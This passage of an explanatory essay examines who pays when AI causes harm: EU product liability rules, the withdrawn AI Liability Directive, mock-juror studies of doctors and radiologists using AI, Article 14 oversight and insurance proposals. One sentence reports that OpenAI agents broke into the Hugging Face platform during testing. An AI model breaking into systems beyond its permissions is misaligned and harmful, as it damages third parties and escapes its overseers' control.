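The directive treats a company that sells software under its own name as the manufacturer, even if someone else wrote it. It also addresses the difficulties that AI creates for claimants. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions. A contract can't exclude the company's liability to the injured person.

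Manufacturers usually escape liability if the defect probably arose after they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, or from missing safety updates, that they still control. So the maker of the adaptive lift that Matthias imagined couldn't escape liability just by showing that the lift had changed its own settings after delivery. The maker could still escape by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that might matter a great deal for AI. Because compensation under these rules doesn't depend on blame, a gap in responsibility need not leave victims without it.

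The chain, however, can't claim compensation under the directive. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damaged property and lost data. The directive doesn't cover property or data used only for work, or financial losses without any of this damage.

A shopper who fell ill after eating the badly stored food would be a natural person with an injury. Her simplest claim would be against the businesses that supplied the food. A claim against the assistant's developer would be harder because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim under the old rules by a newspaper reader injured by a printed health tip. The tip said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot is software and so a product, but a wrong temperature in its answer looks a lot like the horseradish tip.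 Courts will have to decide whether to treat such an error as a defect in the software or as information.

The claim would be easier if the AI system controlled the refrigerator and set it four degrees too warm, because that would be a malfunction in a product. Even if the analyst had carelessly approved the setting, the developer would owe the shopper full compensation, because the directive doesn't let a company pay less when a third party was also at fault. The developer could then ask the consulting firm to contribute, if national law allowed it. But the shopper's own carelessness could reduce her compensation.

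A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people whose claims still depend on fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to give claimants easier access to evidence about high-risk systems and to let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law, while centre-right members said the existing rules were enough.

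Supporters of a new law worry most about two gaps. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), an interview with the Italian MEP Brando Benifei and the policy researcher Risto Uuk, raises the first, which is harm that AI agents do during testing. Stanciuc gives an example from summer 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The product directive gives a company a defence if it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive anyway, because it is a company. The second gap is that responsibility can be spread over several firms in a supply chain, which leaves a claimant who must prove fault unsure whom to sue.

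### Mock jurors and doctors who override AI

Except in product liability, nearly every step in deciding who is liable depends on somebody's opinion of whether a person took reasonable care. Few courts have decided such cases involving AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases, mostly about doctors.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer told 2,000 American adults about a doctor whose decision harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German judges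 rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The patient had ovarian cancer, and the doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose had made her condition worse. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose the doctor gave | What the AI had advised | American adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
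| Standard | Non-standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a scale that ends at 7.)

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. Among Americans, the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose, a small effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points, so agreeing with the AI raised the rating slightly more than following ordinary medical practice did. Among German doctors, the AI's support raised the rating by 0.76 points for a non-standard dose and 0.24 points for a standard one, and the smaller increase may be due to chance.

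Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from following AI, which had been a common worry. They also report that accepting and rejecting non-standard advice were "statistically equivalent", meaning only that the difference was smaller than half a standard deviation. Their analysis excluded nearly half of the American participants, under rules set in advance. The experiment used one story, and the doctors came from four university hospitals.

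Doctors seem to face much more liability when they miss something that the AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein led with more than 1,300 people. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed a stroke patient's brain bleed.

| What participants knew | Share siding with the patient |
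|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants knew how often it wrongly clears scans | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The drop from 56 to 50 per cent could easily be due to chance, so an AI system that makes the same mistake does little to protect the radiologist from liability. When the AI system finds the bleed, the share who find the radiologist liable rises by nearly 20 points, though the radiologist did nothing different. Bernstein suggests that people assume AI gets everything right, which would explain why learning its error rates made them more lenient. Jurors may also reasonably think that a radiologist who had a correct warning had more reason to look again.

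People are less likely to blame a radiologist for a missed bleed if he read the scan twice. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up with 282 people, in which the AI always flagged the scan and the radiologist always missed the bleed. Nearly 75 per cent said he had failed in his duty of care if he read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53 per cent if he had also read it beforehand. With about 140 people in each group, a gap of 22 points is very unlikely to be chance. The injury was the same in both versions, so participants were responding to how he had worked.

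The analyst's situation resembles that of the radiologist whose AI system made the same error, because she accepted a wrong figure. The 50 per cent result suggests that blaming the assistant wouldn't help her much, though evidence of a separate check might, if she had made one. It is harder to guess how a jury would react to the assistant's error rate. The AI system's error rate softened judgements of a radiologist who had read the scan himself, but the assistant's could make the analyst look worse, because she had accepted the figure without reading anything else.

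### What ten points are worth

In the bank studies, people held a human more responsible if the teammate was an AI system. Suppose a similar bias raises the consulting firm's share of the 100,000 euros from 45% to 55% and lowers the developer's from 55% to 45%. If each pays its own share, the firm pays 10,000 euros more and the developer 10,000 euros less. Other liability rules give very different results.

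| Rule | Firm pays at 45 | Firm pays after the shift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | 45,000 | 55,000 | 10,000 |
| The chain can recover only from the firm | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| The firm owes everything once its share passes 50 per cent, and the developer can't pay | 45,000 | 100,000 | 55,000 |
| People rate each party separately, and only the firm's rating rises by 10 | 45,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |

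The third row resembles the law in some American states. In most states, claimants also recover nothing once their own share of the blame passes half. If the harmed person were the AI's user and were suing its developer, a rise in the user's share from 45 to 55 per cent would cut the award from 55,000 to zero. Bias therefore changes awards most near a threshold. In the last row, the firm's rating rises from 45 to 55 while the developer's stays at 55, so the firm's share is only 50 per cent.

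A blame rating also leaves out the decisions a court makes before dividing fault. The court first asks whether each party broke a duty and caused the harm, and the claimant usually has to prove both. If the answer for the developer is no, its share is zero, however many points an observer would have given the software. An AI system can't be a party, so its points must be dropped or given to a person or company, such as the user or the victim. Real jurors also hear witnesses and argue with one another, and judges can overturn unreasonable awards.

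The radiology experiments come closer to a court's first question, whether the defendant is liable, because participants had to answer yes or no. If the share of people siding with the patient were the chance of losing in court, a 100,000 claim would cost the radiologist 56,000 on average without AI and about 74,000 if AI had found the bleed. The true gap could be wider because juries often reach the verdict most of their members favoured at the start, so a 75 per cent majority among individuals may produce an even higher share of verdicts against the radiologist.

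### When a named overseer is in control

Lawmakers often respond to doubts about AI by requiring a human to supervise it. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, disregard or override its output, and stop it. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

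These duties don't apply yet. The EU has adopted the delay that the Commission proposed in 2025, and the duties for areas such as employment and education start on 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). They are otherwise unchanged. They wouldn't cover the analyst's report on depots anyway, but the reasoning applies to anyone whose employer tells them to check an AI system's work.

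An overseer has real control if she can notice an error and do something about it, which takes time, information and authority. Suppose a bank names an employee to approve 200 automated loan decisions in an eight-hour day. If a proper review takes 10 minutes, she can review only 48, and her approval of the other 152 is not a real check. The bank could give her real control by sending her only the 48 most doubtful cases, or by hiring three more full-time reviewers and one part-time.

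The record of overrides is a useful check on human oversight. If the system was wrong in 2 per cent of cases in independent testing, 10,000 decisions should contain about 200 errors. An overseer who has overridden only three of those decisions is either unable to spot errors or unwilling to act on them. A low number of overrides proves little by itself, because an accurate system needs few corrections.

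Overseers' unwillingness to override AI may be rational. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, because others will hold it against them if they are wrong. This caution leads to extra scans and anxiety for patients. An overseer who expects nearly three in four jurors to condemn a mistaken override has less freedom than Article 14 gives her on paper. Cao's account of control in creative work similarly requires that the person be able to reject the system's default direction and take the work in another, not just pick from what the system offers.

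If the overseer lacks these things, the duty mainly supplies someone to blame, as in a moral crumple zone. The EU's code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models partly guards against this. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code requires developers to allocate responsibility for managing severe risks and to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A consulting firm could adopt the same principle by stating, whenever it names a checker, how many hours she has for the work.

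Oversight rules can also help a victim. Under the product directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 14 applies, a developer that gives overseers no practical way to stop its system may find it much harder to defend against an injury claim.

### Who should pay

Keeping liability entirely with the signer is simple and close to what courts already do with lawyers. The signer is usually the last person who can catch an error, and a court doesn't have to reconstruct what the AI contributed, so it avoids most of the biased guesswork about joint work. But some signers can't check what they sign, and if they bear all the liability, the developer and the employer who set the deadline have less reason to prevent the next error. The growth from 149 to 2,184 cases in sixteen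 months suggests that sanctions on signers have not stopped false citations, though there might have been more without them.

Dividing liability according to how much control each party had would be fairer to the analyst if her firm gave her no time to check. It would also give each party a reason to prevent the errors it can. Radiologists are split on a similar question. In a European survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's harmful results, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

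Control is difficult to measure, and the cost of logs and expert witnesses might use up most of a 100,000 euro claim. The people who judge it may also lean towards the human, as in the bank studies. But the experiment with one and two readings shows that ordinary people respond to evidence of how someone worked, so good records should make this approach more accurate.

Strict liability would make developers pay for harm from their systems without proof of fault. The Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak compares AI to a phone charger that explodes, where everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. A developer can also correct an error once for everybody. If 10,000 users each spend 24 minutes checking storage temperatures that the assistant could have got right, they spend 4,000 hours in total.

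A general-purpose assistant is harder to make safe than a charger because the developer doesn't know whether a user will put its answer in a poem or a cold-storage plan. Users who know the developer will pay for harm may check its answers less. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, objects to adding more rules while parts of the AI Act have yet to take effect. There is no evidence yet on how strict liability changes the behaviour of AI developers or their customers. The product directive will start to provide some, but only on injuries and damage to private property or private data.

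Compulsory insurance would make fault matter less to the victim, because the insurer would pay first and then argue with the other parties at its own expense. Car insurance works this way in many countries. Insurers can also charge careful firms less, for instance those that record who checked each safety figure.

To set a price, the insurer has to know how often reports cause losses. If one report in 2,000 causes a loss of 100,000 euros, the expected cost is 50 euros a report, and if one in 200 does, it is 500 euros. The court database can't be used to calculate this rate because it leaves out filings that caused no trouble. Insurers that can't estimate the risk may exclude AI from their policies or charge everyone for the worst case, and insured firms may become less careful. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the second radiology study, suggests that the mock-juror studies could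 help with decisions about buying AI products or settling claims. They could also help insurers set prices.

Using these proposals in sequence is probably better than choosing one. The firm that signed would first pay the victim through its insurer, so a company like the grocery chain would not have to investigate someone else's software. An injured victim could also claim directly from the developer without proving fault. The firm, its insurer and the developer would then divide the cost based on who controlled what. An insurer with thousands of claims has the resources to read the version history of the analyst's report, and it can notice if the same assistant keeps getting storage temperatures wrong.
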